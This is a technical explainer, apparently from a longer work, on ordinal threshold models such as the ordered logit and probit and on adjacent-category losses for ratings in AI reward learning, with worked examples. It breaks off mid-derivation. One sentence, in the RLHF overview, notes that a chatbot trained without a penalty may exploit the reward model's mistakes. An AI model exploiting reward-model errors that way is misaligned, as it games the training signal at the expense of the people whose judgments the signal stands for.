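# Ordinal threshold models for ratings in reward learning

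## Why not treat a rating as a number?

An ordinal threshold model is a statistical model for answers on a short ordered scale, such as 1 to 5 or "very bad" to "very good". It treats each answer as a noisy report of the interval in which a hidden quantity lies, and it estimates the boundaries of the intervals from data. Econometricians, psychologists and medical researchers use such models for survey answers. Reward learning is the part of machine learning that infers from human judgments what an AI system should aim for. There, the hidden quantity is how good a chatbot's response or a stretch of a robot's behaviour is, and the answers are people's grades. A simpler method is to treat the grade as a number and fit a model to it, so the case for a more elaborate model depends on what goes wrong with the simpler one.

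### Reward models and human judgments

People can often recognise good behaviour that they cannot define. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg, where it is unclear how to write success as a formula over the robot's sensor readings. The paper's method instead learns a reward model from human judgments. A reward model is a learned function r that gives a response or a stretch of behaviour a single number, which serves as the training signal for an AI system. The system acts, people judge short samples of what it did, and training adjusts r, a neural network, to predict their judgments. Meanwhile, reinforcement learning adjusts the system's policy, its rule for choosing what to do, to collect as much predicted reward as possible. Contractors took three to five seconds per judgment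 on average, and people judged less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment.

Chatbot developers follow much the same route. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes a sequence in which developers first fine-tune a language model on answers that people wrote. To build the reward model, they then replace a language model's last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train the result on human judgments. Finally, they train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly on reward minus a penalty for straying from the fine-tuned version. Without the penalty, the chatbot may exploit the reward model's mistakes.

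The feedback mode is the form in which developers ask for a judgment. In a comparison, a person says which of two items is better. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma", while another names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source. The person comparing them prefers the second answer. Christiano and colleagues showed viewers pairs of video clips of simulated robots, each one to two seconds long. The viewer could pick one, call them equal, or decline to compare them.

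A rating is a label from a short ordered scale, given to one item judged alone. Wang, Dong and colleagues (*HelpSteer2*, 2024) had about 1,000 annotators score chatbot responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other attributes. For helpfulness, a 4 means the response is completely in the spirit of the request, a 2 means it helps in part but misses the overall goal, and a 0 means it misses the essence of what the user wanted. For robots, White, Wu and colleagues (*Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2024) showed people one segment (a short stretch of behaviour) at a time and asked them to grade it on a scale that might run from "very bad" to "very good". They prefer ratings partly because a person who compares two poor segments can't say that both are bad.

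### Comparisons and the hidden reward

Comparisons already have a standard statistical treatment, the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the chance that A beats B depend only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any difference into a probability, and a difference of zero into one half. Suppose the reward model gives A a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1. From the difference of 1, it predicts that a person will choose A with probability 0.73. The training loss for one comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. If the person picks A, the loss is 0.31. If the person picks B, the loss is 1.31, and training changes the rewards much more, moving them towards each other. Adding 10 to both rewards would change neither loss. Comparisons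 therefore determine the differences between rewards but not their overall level, as Liu and colleagues point out.

The threshold model builds on a second reading of the same formula. Each item has a true reward that nobody observes. A person who compares A with B perceives the difference r(A) − r(B) plus a random error, and picks A when the sum is positive. If the error follows the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal, the chance of picking A is exactly σ(r(A) − r(B)). Christiano and colleagues similarly describe their reward function as a latent factor behind the judgments. They also assume a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people occasionally make mistakes even when the difference in reward is very large.

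This picture applies to ratings as well as comparisons. A person who rates a single response perceives its reward plus some error, and reports the category that impression falls into. The boundaries between neighbouring categories, called cutpoints, must also be estimated from data. The two most common shortcuts don't use cutpoints.

### Regression and plain classification

Regression treats the rating y as a number and trains r to minimise the squared error (r − y)². With enough data, the best r for a given response is the average rating that people would give it. Wang and colleagues trained their reward models this way on the 0-to-4 scores. This method assumes that a step from 1 to 2 is worth as much as a step from 3 to 4. Wieditz (2024), in *A brief introduction on latent variable based ordinal regression models*, lists other difficulties with linear regression on scales with few levels.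 It can predict values above the top category or below the bottom one. It also assumes that answers vary equally across the scale, but people give nearly identical answers for items near the ends and more varied answers for items in the middle.

Plain classification makes no assumption about the spacing between categories. The model outputs a probability for each category, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the category the person chose. This loss ignores the order of the categories. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) objects that it takes no account of a rating of 3 being closer to 4 than to 1. Suppose a person gave a 4. One model put probability 0.3 on 4 and 0.7 on 3, while another put 0.3 on 4 and 0.7 on 1. Both incur a loss of 1.20, though the first was nearly right. A classifier used as a reward model must also produce a single number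 for the policy to maximise. The obvious way to get one is to average the category numbers, weighted by their probabilities, but this brings back the equal spacing that classification was supposed to avoid.

*Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) compared the two shortcuts, regression and classification, on reward models that grade the individual steps of a solution. Regression did better on every benchmark when the dataset had three labels (negative, neutral and positive), and the results were nearly identical when it had two. But in the three-label case, the classifier was trained with neutral steps merged into the positive ones, so it had less information. The result therefore favours keeping the middle grade, but it hardly tests whether that grade lies halfway between the other two.

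*WildReward* (2026) trains reward models on the reactions of chatbot users, sorted into four levels from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. It uses an ordinal objective because ordinary regression would treat the levels as evenly spaced.

### How an average can mislead

Raters may well use categories of unequal width. Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, suggest that people may move easily from 3 to 4 on a five-point scale but reserve 5 for something exceptional. For example, raters might give a 4 once the hidden reward passes 2, and a 5 only once it passes 5. If a first revision of a chatbot raises the reward of its responses from 1.8 to 2.2, the average rating rises from 3 to 4. If a second revision raises the reward from 2.2 to 4.8, the average stays at 4. Someone who treats the ratings as numbers will credit the first revision with a full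 point and the second with nothing, although the second raised the reward by more than six times as much. Error in the raters' impressions would reduce this distortion but not remove it.

The ends of the scale cause problems even when the categories have equal width. In the next example, the boundaries are at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, and raters' impressions follow a normal distribution around each response's mean. Raters largely agree about response A (standard deviation 0.5) but disagree widely about response B (standard deviation 2).

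| Response | Mean hidden reward | Rated 1 | Rated 2 | Rated 3 | Rated 4 | Rated 5 | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 2% | 48% | 50% | 4.48 |
| B | 5.0 | 4% | 7% | 12% | 17% | 60% | 4.23 |

B has the higher hidden reward but the lower average. Raters who like it cannot score it above 5, so their enthusiasm does little to raise the average, while raters who dislike it can choose any of the four lower categories. Ratings in real reward data also cluster near the top of the scale. In HelpSteer2, coherence scores average 3.64 out of 4 because current chatbots seldom write incoherently.

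The reversal occurs only because the spread of error differs between responses. The average rating on a five-point scale equals 1 plus the probabilities of a rating above 1, above 2, above 3 and above 4. If all responses share the same boundaries and the same spread of error, each of those probabilities rises with the hidden reward, and so does their sum. Averaging then keeps responses in the right order, though it can compress the distances between them.

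One may also doubt that B is the better response. Its advantage comes from impressions above 4.5, which are all recorded as a 5 however high they are. The model estimates how high they go by assuming that impressions follow a normal curve. A developer who distrusts that assumption, or who would rather avoid responses that a tenth of raters dislike, could reasonably stay with A.

### The evidence from statistics

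Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, made these errors widely known. A metric model treats category labels as measured quantities, as averages, t-tests and ordinary regression do. They searched three psychology journals for articles that mentioned "Likert" (the usual name for agree-disagree and similar scales), and found that every article that analysed ordinal data had used a metric model. They also demonstrated three kinds of error with a chart that plots the average rating against the hidden mean and spread, and marks pairs of groups. One pair has equal hidden means but very different average ratings, which is a false alarm. Another has different hidden means but equal average ratings, which is a miss. In the last pair, the group with the higher hidden mean has the lower average rating.

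*Ordinal Models*, a set of teaching slides, gives a real example of a reversal using viewers' IMDb ratings of two films. A t-test puts the second film ahead by 0.14 standard deviations, while a threshold model with normal errors puts it behind by 0.20, and neither confidence interval includes zero. The slides describe the example as cherry-picked and note that nobody knows how often such conflicts occur. This threshold model also estimated a separate spread for each film. Standard threshold models assume a single spread, so switching to one would not necessarily prevent a reversal.

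Syiem and Velloso examined 94 papers from the main 2024 conference in human-computer interaction, a field that relies heavily on questionnaires. They counted 527 classifiable statistical tests on ordinal data, of which 319 assumed metric data. They also reanalysed a virtual-reality training study by Fitton and colleagues, who had used analysis of variance (a standard test for differences between group averages) and found no effect of training condition on any of nine workload scales. Using threshold models, Syiem and Velloso found differences between two of the conditions on physical demand (p = 0.019) and stress (p = 0.037). This is weak support for their case, because nine scales with three contrasts each make 27 tests, and chance alone would produce one or two such results at the 5% level. A rank-based test, which also avoids treating ratings as measured quantities, showed no significant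 difference in physical demand.

Howcroft and Rieser (2021) provide better evidence on missed differences in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, which uses ratings of computer-generated text. They fitted threshold models to existing datasets, used the fitted models to simulate new experiments with a known difference between two systems, and counted how often each analysis detected it. The threshold model always did better, most clearly when raters varied a lot and the difference was small. With 50 texts, it detected differences about as often as the linear model did with 100. This factor of two is probably an overestimate, because the data were simulated from threshold models, which put the linear model at a disadvantage.

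All of this work concerns comparisons between groups in experiments. Regression on ratings fits the same average for each response, so the mechanism carries over to reward models, but these studies have no data on how often it does damage there.

### In defence of averaging

Norman (2010) defended metric methods in *Likert scales, levels of measurement and the "laws" of statistics*, objecting to reviewers who fault analysis of variance, regression and correlation merely because the data come from Likert scales. Regression is practical for reward learning because it needs one output and no cutpoints, and its predictions are in the units of the rating scale. It can also work very well. A regression-trained model from Wang and colleagues led the RewardBench leaderboard in June 2024 with 92.0%. However, that score reflects how often a reward model ranks the better of two responses higher, and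 ranking is the task in which uneven spacing between ratings does the least harm.

A calculation also supports treating ratings as numbers, as long as responses stay away from the ends of the scale. With the evenly spaced boundaries from before and a standard deviation of 1 for every response, the average rating rises by 0.93 when the hidden reward goes from 3 to 4, close to the true increase of 1. It rises by 0.69 from 4 to 5, and by only 0.31 from 5 to 6. *Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (2026), a study of video captions with seven-point ratings, uses this kind of reasoning to predict that linear and ordinal analyses will agree where few ratings are at the top or bottom of the scale. Its quality ratings met that condition better than its ratings of understanding, of which up to 37% were at the top.

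Every response in HelpSteer2 has scores from at least three people. Averaging them reduces the influence of any one person's error but does not correct the scale. A thousand raters for responses A and B above would only make us more certain that the averages are 4.48 and 4.23. Liddell and Kruschke likewise found that averaging several ordinal measurements did not fix the errors that come from treating them as numbers.

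Treating a rating as a number is easier to defend when the scale has many levels. Wieditz writes that least squares is then usually less problematic and easier to interpret, and that a threshold model may have too many cutpoints to fit. With only a few levels, the advice is to prefer the threshold model, and the scales in reward learning tend to be short: three labels for solution steps, four for the reactions of chatbot users, and five for helpfulness.

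## How does a threshold model turn a hidden score into a rating?

On a five-point scale, a threshold model has four cutpoints, ψ₁ < ψ₂ < ψ₃ < ψ₄. The model represents the rater's impression of a response as r + ε, where r is the response's reward and ε is a random error. An impression below ψ₁ becomes a 1, an impression between ψ₁ and ψ₂ becomes a 2, and so on up to a 5 for anything above ψ₄.

### From an impression to five probabilities

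The rating y is at most k when the impression r + ε is no higher than ψₖ, which means that ε is no higher than ψₖ − r. Write F(t) for the probability that the error is at most t. Then

P(y ≤ k) = F(ψₖ − r).

For a rating of exactly k, the impression must lie below ψₖ but above ψₖ₋₁, so its probability is a difference of two such terms:

P(y = k) = F(ψₖ − r) − F(ψₖ₋₁ − r).

The second term is 0 for a rating of 1, and the first term is 1 for the top rating, because no cutpoint lies beyond either end of the scale.

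Completing the model requires choosing F, the cumulative distribution function of the errors. If the errors follow the standard logistic distribution, F is the function σ from the Bradley-Terry model, and the model is called the ordered logit. If they follow the standard normal distribution, F is the standard normal cumulative distribution function Φ, and the model is called the ordered probit.

For a new worked example, put the cutpoints at −2, −0.5, 1 and 2.5, and let response A have a reward of 0.8. The ordered logit then gives these probabilities:

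| Rating k | Cutpoint above it, ψₖ | ψₖ − r | P(y ≤ k) | P(y = k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −2.8 | 0.057 | 0.057 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −1.3 | 0.214 | 0.157 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.550 | 0.336 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 0.846 | 0.296 |
| 5 | none | – | 1 | 0.154 |

The reward of 0.8 lies inside the interval for a 3, but raters give a 3 only a third of the time. The intervals are 1.5 wide and the standard logistic error has a standard deviation of about 1.81, so impressions often fall one interval away from the one containing the reward, and sometimes two. A 4 is nearly as likely as a 3 because 0.8 is close to the upper edge of its interval.

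Rearranging the ordered-logit formula shows what a change in reward does:

log [P(y > k) / P(y ≤ k)] = r − ψₖ.

Adding 1 to r multiplies the odds of exceeding each cutpoint by the same factor, e (about 2.72). If response A's reward rose from 0.8 to 1.8, its chance of a 4 or better would go from 0.45 to 0.69, and its chance of a 5 from 0.15 to 0.33. This property, called proportional odds, is restrictive because a single number, r, has to determine the whole spread of ratings. Suppose half the raters love a response and half hate it. With these cutpoints, the model makes a 1 and a 5 equally likely only at r = 0.25, where each has a probability of just 0.10.

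### Logistic or normal errors

The probit is the older of the two. Greene traces these models to the 1930s, when Chester Bliss related the dose of a pesticide to whether an insect died. In 1957, Aitchison and Silvey extended the idea from two categories to several ordered ones. McKelvey and Zavoina (1975) developed the ordered probit for social science and applied it to votes in Congress on the 1965 Medicare bill. Peter McCullagh's 1980 paper on regression for ordinal data put the logit and other choices of F into one family, now known as cumulative-link models.

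McKelvey and Zavoina assumed that the hidden variable is a real, measurable quantity and that crude data collection records whole ranges of its values as single categories. A survey analyst can often stay neutral on whether it exists and treat it as a convenient way to get probabilities. In reward learning, though, the hidden variable is what developers want from the model. After training, they keep r and no longer need the cutpoints.

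All of these early models computed the hidden score as a weighted sum of a few measured features, but the formulas don't require a weighted sum. Chu and Ghahramani (2005) instead used a flexible function learned by a Gaussian process, and a reward model uses a neural network.

In the middle of the scale, the choice between logistic and normal errors hardly matters once their spreads match. Normal errors with a standard deviation of 1.7 give response A probabilities of 0.05, 0.17, 0.32, 0.29 and 0.16, all within 0.02 of the logit's. The two differ in the tails. If a careless rater gives a 1 to an excellent response with r = 6, the probability of that rating is about 1 in 3,000 under the logit and 1 in 800,000 under the probit. The training losses are 8.0 and 13.6, and the probit's gradient with respect to the reward is nearly three times as large. The probit's gradient also keeps growing with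 the size of the error, while the logit's never exceeds 1 in magnitude. Ratings from tired or distracted people therefore distort the reward less under the logit. Wieditz mentions the Cauchy distribution, which is even less sensitive to outlying ratings, as an option when extreme ratings are more likely.

Convenience also affects the choice of error distribution. Thuy, Loginova and Benoit (2025), in *Ordinality in Discrete-level Question Difficulty Estimation*, prefer logistic errors because the derivative has a closed form and neural-network software already includes the sigmoid function. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) uses an ordered probit, which assumes normal errors, to estimate how a language model behaves on each of many prompts. Its algorithm repeatedly draws a plausible hidden impression for each rating, updates each prompt's mean as if those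 impressions were data, and redraws the cutpoints. Updating the means is simple only because a normal prior and normal errors combine into another normal distribution.

### How one rating moves the reward

As with comparisons, the training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the observed answer. For the ordered logit, a little algebra splits this loss into three parts:

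loss = −log σ(ψₖ − r) − log σ(r − ψₖ₋₁) − log(1 − e^(−(ψₖ − ψₖ₋₁))).

The first part of the loss penalises a reward above the interval's upper cutpoint, and the second penalises a reward below the lower cutpoint. The third depends only on the interval's width. *On the Consistency of Ordinal Regression Methods* (2014) uses a factorisation of this kind to prove that the loss is convex in the differences ψₖ − r. So if r is a weighted sum of features, gradient descent cannot get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global. This guarantee does not hold for a neural network, because its output is not a linear function of its weights.

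The split form is also safer to compute. In 32-bit arithmetic, σ(t) rounds to exactly 1 once t passes about 17. If a reward lies that far below an interval, both terms of the original difference become 1, the probability becomes 0, and the loss becomes infinite.

Differentiating with respect to r removes the third part and leaves

gradient = P(y > k) − P(y < k) = 1 − P(y ≤ k) − P(y ≤ k − 1).

The gradient is thus the probability the model had given to higher ratings than the one observed, minus the probability it had given to lower ones. Training moves r in the opposite direction to the gradient. For response A at r = 0.8, the five possible ratings have these effects:

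| Rating given | Loss | Gradient | Effect on r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.86 | 0.94 | lowers it strongly |
| 2 | 1.85 | 0.73 | lowers it |
| 3 | 1.09 | 0.24 | lowers it slightly |
| 4 | 1.22 | −0.40 | raises it |
| 5 | 1.87 | −0.85 | raises it strongly |

A rating of 3 lowers the reward from 0.8, even though 0.8 is inside the interval for a 3. For an inner category, the gradient is zero only when a higher rating and a lower rating are equally likely. Because the logistic curve is symmetric, this happens midway between the two cutpoints. A 3 therefore moves r towards 0.25, and a 4 moves it towards 1.75.

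The end categories have no midpoint where the gradient reaches zero. For a 5 the gradient is −σ(ψ₄ − r), which is negative at every value of r. It is −0.5 when r sits on the top cutpoint at 2.5, about −0.08 at r = 5, and about −0.007 at r = 7.5. The bottom category works the same way in the other direction. The threshold model handles the ceiling that distorts averages by treating a 5 as evidence that the reward is at least near the top interval, with no upper limit.

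When several people rate the same response, the best-fitting reward balances their ratings. If three people give it a 5, a fourth gives it a 3, and the network can output any reward, the best fit is r = 3.36. If all four give it a 5, no rating pulls the reward down, so the best-fitting reward is infinite.

### Learning the cutpoints beside a network

Gradient descent adjusts the cutpoints together with the network's weights. Each cutpoint is affected only by ratings in the two categories it separates. A rating of 4 raises ψ₄ and lowers ψ₃, which widens the interval for a 4, while a rating of 5 lowers ψ₄. If all responses had the same reward, the cutpoints would settle where the model's probability for each rating matched that rating's observed share. When rewards differ, ratings still move the cutpoints in these directions, but the network's predicted rewards explain part of the variation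 in ratings.

The cutpoints must stay in order, or some categories would get negative probabilities. The usual solution is to train the gaps instead of the cutpoints. Thuy and colleagues fix the lowest cutpoint at 0 and build each later one from the one before:

ψₖ = ψₖ₋₁ + exp(δₖ).

The parameters δₖ can take any value because the exponential makes every gap positive. Raising δ₂ moves ψ₂ and all the cutpoints above it up by the same amount, so the higher intervals keep their widths. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use the same method to keep cutpoints in order when they train reward models on graded comparisons. Their cutpoints divide the range of reward differences.

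Thuy and colleagues start with gaps that make all categories equally likely under the logistic curve. For five categories, this puts the cutpoints at 0, 0.98, 1.79 and 2.77, with the network's output starting at the centre, 1.39. They also set the learning rate for the gaps and for the output's constant term 100 times higher than for the rest of the network. Developers fine-tune a pretrained network in very small steps to preserve what it has learned, but steps that small would leave the cutpoints almost fixed at their starting values. Under an optimiser such as Adam, each step changes a parameter by at most roughly the learning rate, so at a rate of 0.00001 a cutpoint would move by only about 0.1 in 10,000 steps.

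Some evidence suggests that threshold models work with deep networks, though it does not yet come from reward models trained on ratings. Vargas, Gutiérrez and Hervás-Martínez (2019), in *Cumulative link models for deep ordinal classification*, put a cumulative-link output on image-recognition networks and beat ordinary classification on two datasets. They also used a loss that penalises distant errors more heavily, which makes the output layer's contribution harder to judge. Thuy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to predict the difficulty of exam questions, including a set with seven levels from grade 3 to grade 9. The ordered logit did considerably better than the alternatives on complex tasks. Their measure scores the whole predicted distribution and gives credit for putting probability near the right level. Regression outputs a single level instead of spreading probability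 across several, so part of its lower score comes from the measure.

#### Categories with few labels

A cutpoint is hard to estimate precisely when few ratings fall on one side of it. With 10,000 ratings of responses with similar rewards, the standard error of ψ₁ is about 0.03 if 1,200 of the ratings are 1s, but about 0.29 if only 12 are. In the second case, a few careless ratings could shift the estimate noticeably. The other cutpoints are mostly unaffected because they have many ratings on both sides. For the same reason, a rare category in the middle of the scale does less harm than one at the end.

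An empty category is worse because it leaves a parameter with no finite estimate. If nobody ever gives a 4, the likelihood is highest when the interval for a 4 has no width, so the gap parameter goes towards minus infinity. If nobody gives a 5, ψ₄ goes towards infinity. The practical remedy is to merge the empty or nearly empty category with its neighbour. The threshold model still applies after the merge, since merging 4 and 5, for example, removes ψ₄ without changing the meaning of r or the other cutpoints.

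The shared scale helps when an item has few ratings. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* points out that one observed 5 also raises the model's estimated probability of a 4, because both probabilities depend on the same hidden mean. For response A, raising r from 0.8 to 1.2 increases the probability of a 5 from 0.15 to 0.21 and of a 4 from 0.30 to 0.34. If each category's frequency were estimated separately, a 5 would provide no information about 4s.

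#### When the best fit is infinite

No finite reward best fits four ratings of 5, and the same problem can affect the whole model. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if every training example lies in its correct interval, multiplying all rewards and cutpoints by a constant greater than 1 lowers the loss, so there is no finite optimum. Their proof concerns reward differences, but the same argument applies to ratings because stretching the scale without changing the size of the error makes each correct interval more probable.

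In *The Geometry of Existence and Uniqueness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, Sablica, Hornik and Rusch (2026) give the exact condition for a finite best fit to exist when the score is linear in its parameters. There is no finite best fit if the parameters can be moved steadily in some direction without ever narrowing the interval around any observed rating, measured from that item's score. Otherwise, a finite best fit exists, and it is unique under mild conditions on the errors. A single linear program can check this. They argue that analysts who see enormous coefficients tend to blame the optimiser when the data are at fault.

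A large network can often fit its training ratings closely enough to create the problem, so a reward model needs regularization. Afsharrad and colleagues add a penalty on the squared size of the cutpoints and found that without it the cutpoints kept growing. For ratings, this penalty would not be enough, because even with fixed cutpoints, the loss on a response rated only 5 keeps falling as its score rises. Developers must also limit the network's weights or stop training early.

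### What ratings alone leave undetermined

A parameter is identified if unlimited data of a given kind would determine its value. Ratings alone do not identify the level or the unit of the reward scale.

Rewards and cutpoints enter the formula only through ψₖ − r, so ratings can't determine their overall level. Adding 10 to response A's reward and to all four cutpoints leaves every probability unchanged. Software therefore fixes one value at 0, either the lowest cutpoint, as Thuy and colleagues do, or the constant term in the score, as Wieditz does. Jackman, in *Models for Ordered Outcomes*, calls the first convention arbitrary and a matter of programming convenience. He suggests choosing a meaningful hidden scale where possible, for example by setting cutpoints in money or votes.

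The unit drops out for a similar reason. Let s be the noise scale, the spread of the error in people's impressions. The general formula is

P(y ≤ k) = F((ψₖ − r)/s).

If the reward r, every cutpoint ψₖ and the noise scale s all double, the rating probabilities do not change. The ordered logit and probit fix the scale by setting s = 1, so reward is measured in units of the rater's own error. Suppose two groups of raters have the same underlying rewards and cutpoints, but one group's impressions are twice as noisy. A model fitted to the noisier group will have rewards and cutpoints half as large. Small fitted rewards can therefore mean that responses differ little or that people judge them unreliably.

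Developers can also fix two cutpoints and estimate s. Setting the lowest at 1.5 and the highest at 4.5 puts rewards in approximately the units of the five-point scale, and leaves the middle cutpoints free to show where the categories are uneven. This changes the units but not the predictions. The situation is different when the data also include comparisons, because comparisons have their own noise scale and must share r with the ratings.

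Ratings identify where a response's score r lies relative to each cutpoint ψₖ. The difference r − ψₖ is the same under every convention for setting the level of the scores. Unlike comparisons, ratings can therefore show that two responses are both below the cutpoint between "bad" and "acceptable".

### Thumbs up and the all-threshold loss

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down button is a scale with two categories and one cutpoint. The chance of a thumbs up is

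P(up) = 1 − σ(ψ₁ − r) = σ(r − ψ₁),

which is ordinary logistic regression. With ψ₁ set to 0 by convention, it is simply σ(r). It is also the Bradley-Terry formula for a contest between the response and an imaginary opponent whose reward is ψ₁. Someone who gives a thumbs up has in effect compared the response with a standard.

Longer scales have one standard per cutpoint, and the chance of a rating above k is the chance of beating the standard at ψₖ. In a threshold model, one impression faces all the standards at once, so a response that beats the standard at ψ₃ must also have beaten those at ψ₁ and ψ₂. Rennie and Srebro (2005), in *Loss Functions for Preference Levels*, proposed a loss that ignores this connection and adds up a separate penalty for each cutpoint. In its logistic form, the all-threshold loss for a rating y is

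Σ over cutpoints below y of −log σ(r − ψₗ) + Σ over the other cutpoints of −log σ(ψₗ − r).

If response A receives a 4, its reward should lie above the first three cutpoints and below the fourth. The penalties for the four cutpoints, in order, are 0.06, 0.24, 0.80 and 0.17, which total 1.27. Most of the total comes from the third cutpoint, because the reward of 0.8 is below that cutpoint's value of 1.

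The gradient in r is the model's expected rating minus the actual one, where the expected rating is 1 plus the sum of the chances of beating each standard. For response A, the expected rating is 3.33, so a rating of 4 gives a gradient of −0.67 and a rating of 1 gives 2.33. The ordered logit's gradients for the same ratings are −0.40 and 0.94. The all-threshold loss thus responds much more strongly to large misses, with a gradient of up to 4 in size on a five-point scale, compared with 1 for the ordered logit. This is useful if a large miss means that the network's score is wrong, but harmful if the rater clicked the wrong button.

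Rennie and Srebro tested several losses on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. Least squares had an average error of 1.33 points, while every threshold or classification method had an average error below 0.8, with the all-threshold loss doing best. The least-squares figure looks suspiciously high, since always guessing 3 on a five-point scale would never be off by more than 2, so it may have been a weak baseline. Comparing the all-threshold loss with their immediate-threshold loss, which penalises only the two cutpoints next to the observed rating, is more informative. The all-threshold loss had a clearly smaller average error (p < 10⁻¹⁶), but its advantage in predicting the exact rating could easily be due to chance (p < 0.14).

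In its logistic form, the immediate-threshold loss is the ordered-logit loss above without the term that depends on the interval's width, so both losses have the same gradient with respect to r. The penalty in this form grows steadily with the distance from the interval, contrary to Afsharrad and colleagues' statement that the immediate-threshold loss treats all misclassifications equally, whatever their severity. But it lacks the ordered logit's protection against collapsing intervals, which comes from the width term becoming infinite if a category that contains ratings shrinks to zero width.

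*On the Consistency of Ordinal Regression Methods* shows that the ordered logit and the logistic all-threshold loss both reach their minimum when each ψₖ − r equals the true log-odds of a rating at or below k. With unlimited data, either loss will therefore recover the same rewards and cutpoints if ratings follow an ordered logit. Real ratings will not follow the model exactly, so the two losses will give different fits. The paper also proves that a model whose all-threshold loss is near the minimum must have an average miss near the minimum, and gives a counterexample showing that this bound fails for the ordered logit.

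### Adjacent-category models

Another family of models looks only at neighbouring categories. In place of the odds of being above or below a cutpoint, it makes the odds between one rating and the next depend on the reward:

log [P(y = k + 1) / P(y = k)] = r − cₖ.

*What is an Ordinal Latent Trait Model?* (2019) credits this form, called the partial credit model, to Masters in 1982, with related work by Andrich in 1978. Educational testers use it for questions that can earn partial marks. The constant cₖ is the reward at which ratings k and k + 1 are equally likely. It is not the boundary of an interval, and the constants need not increase with k. If c₂ is above c₃, a rating of 3 is never the most likely.

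The two kinds of constant are not interchangeable. If c₁ to c₄ are set to the ordered logit's cutpoints of −2, −0.5, 1 and 2.5, response A's probabilities become 0.01, 0.12, 0.44, 0.36 and 0.07. These are more concentrated than the ordered logit's because the effect of r accumulates along the scale, so raising r by 1 multiplies the odds of a 5 against a 1 by e⁴, or about 55.

Taking e to the power of minus the all-threshold loss for each of the five ratings, then rescaling the results to add up to 1, gives exactly the adjacent-category model with cₖ = ψₖ. Both have gradients of the same form, the expected rating minus the actual one. If every response has its own freely fitted reward and the constants are shared, the best fit matches each response's expected rating to the average of its observed ratings. The adjacent-category model then ranks responses in the same order as their average ratings,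 though the distances between them differ.

*Risk prediction models for discrete ordinal outcomes* (2021) notes that the adjacent-category model becomes ordinary multi-class logistic regression if the effect of each feature may differ from one pair of neighbouring categories to the next. Requiring each feature to have the same effect across all pairs makes the model use the order of the categories and yields a single reward.

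The case against the adjacent-category model, known here as the partial credit model, is mainly about how raters choose. *On the Structure of Ordered Latent Trait Models* (2019) finds the threshold model easy to interpret as a coarse reading of a hidden quantity, but an underlying process for the partial credit model harder to obtain. Sablica and colleagues supply one. They show that the model is equivalent to a rater picking the most appealing category, where each category's appeal is made up of a systematic part and its own independent error. This is a natural account of choosing among five brands of coffee but a strange one of choosing between 3 and 4 on a scale, because an error that makes a 4 look too generous should make a 5 look too generous as well.

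If a dataset's publisher combines 4s and 5s, a threshold model for the original scale still holds for the shorter one with the same rewards. An adjacent-category model generally does not, because the odds of "4 or 5" against 3 are no longer a simple exponential function of the reward r. Some reward datasets have had categories merged, as with the solution steps whose neutral labels became positive. A reward that depended on how finely the scale was divided would be hard to apply to other datasets.

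## How does rating-based reinforcement learning work?

White and colleagues introduced the method that gave rating-based reinforcement learning its name. Like a threshold model, it gives every segment a hidden score and uses cutpoints to divide the scores into categories. However, its probability formula is an adjacent-category model, and its cutpoints don't come from maximum likelihood. Most later methods either keep this formula or are alternatives to it.

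### From rated segments to a loss

The person picks one of n ratings for each segment. The reward model r gives a number to every step of the segment, and the discounted sum of these numbers is the segment's predicted return. The method then rescales the returns so that the lowest in the dataset becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

R = (return − lowest return) / (highest return − lowest return).

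The cutpoints lie on this rescaled axis and run from B₀ = 0 to Bₙ = 1. The method sets the interior cutpoints from the number of segments given each rating. If a person has rated three segments "bad", five "ok" and two "good", the method sorts the ten values of R and puts B₁ halfway between the third and fourth and B₂ halfway between the eighth and ninth. Three predicted returns then fall in the "bad" interval, matching the person's count, but they may not belong to the three segments the person called bad.

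The predicted probability of rating i, counting from 0, is

Q(i) = exp[−k(R − Bᵢ)(R − Bᵢ₊₁)] / Σⱼ exp[−k(R − Bⱼ)(R − Bⱼ₊₁)].

The product (R − Bᵢ)(R − Bᵢ₊₁) is negative only when R lies between the two cutpoints, so the interval that contains R gets the highest probability. The researcher chooses the constant k, which controls how sharply the probabilities differ. Training minimises −log Q for the rating the person gave.

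White and colleagues illustrate the formula with five equal categories and k = 30. For a segment at R = 0.5, the exponent is 0.3 for "ok", −0.9 for both "bad" and "good", and −4.5 for each of the two extreme ratings. The corresponding exponentials are 1.35, 0.41 and 0.01. Their sum over all five categories is 2.19, so "ok" has a probability of 1.35/2.19, or 0.62.

| R | Very bad | Bad | Ok | Good | Very good |
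|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

### The squared term cancels

Multiplying out the product gives R² − (Bᵢ + Bᵢ₊₁)R + BᵢBᵢ₊₁. The R² is the same for every category, so it cancels when the formula divides by the sum. For two neighbouring ratings this leaves

log [Q(i+1) / Q(i)] = k(Bᵢ₊₂ − Bᵢ)(R − Bᵢ₊₁).

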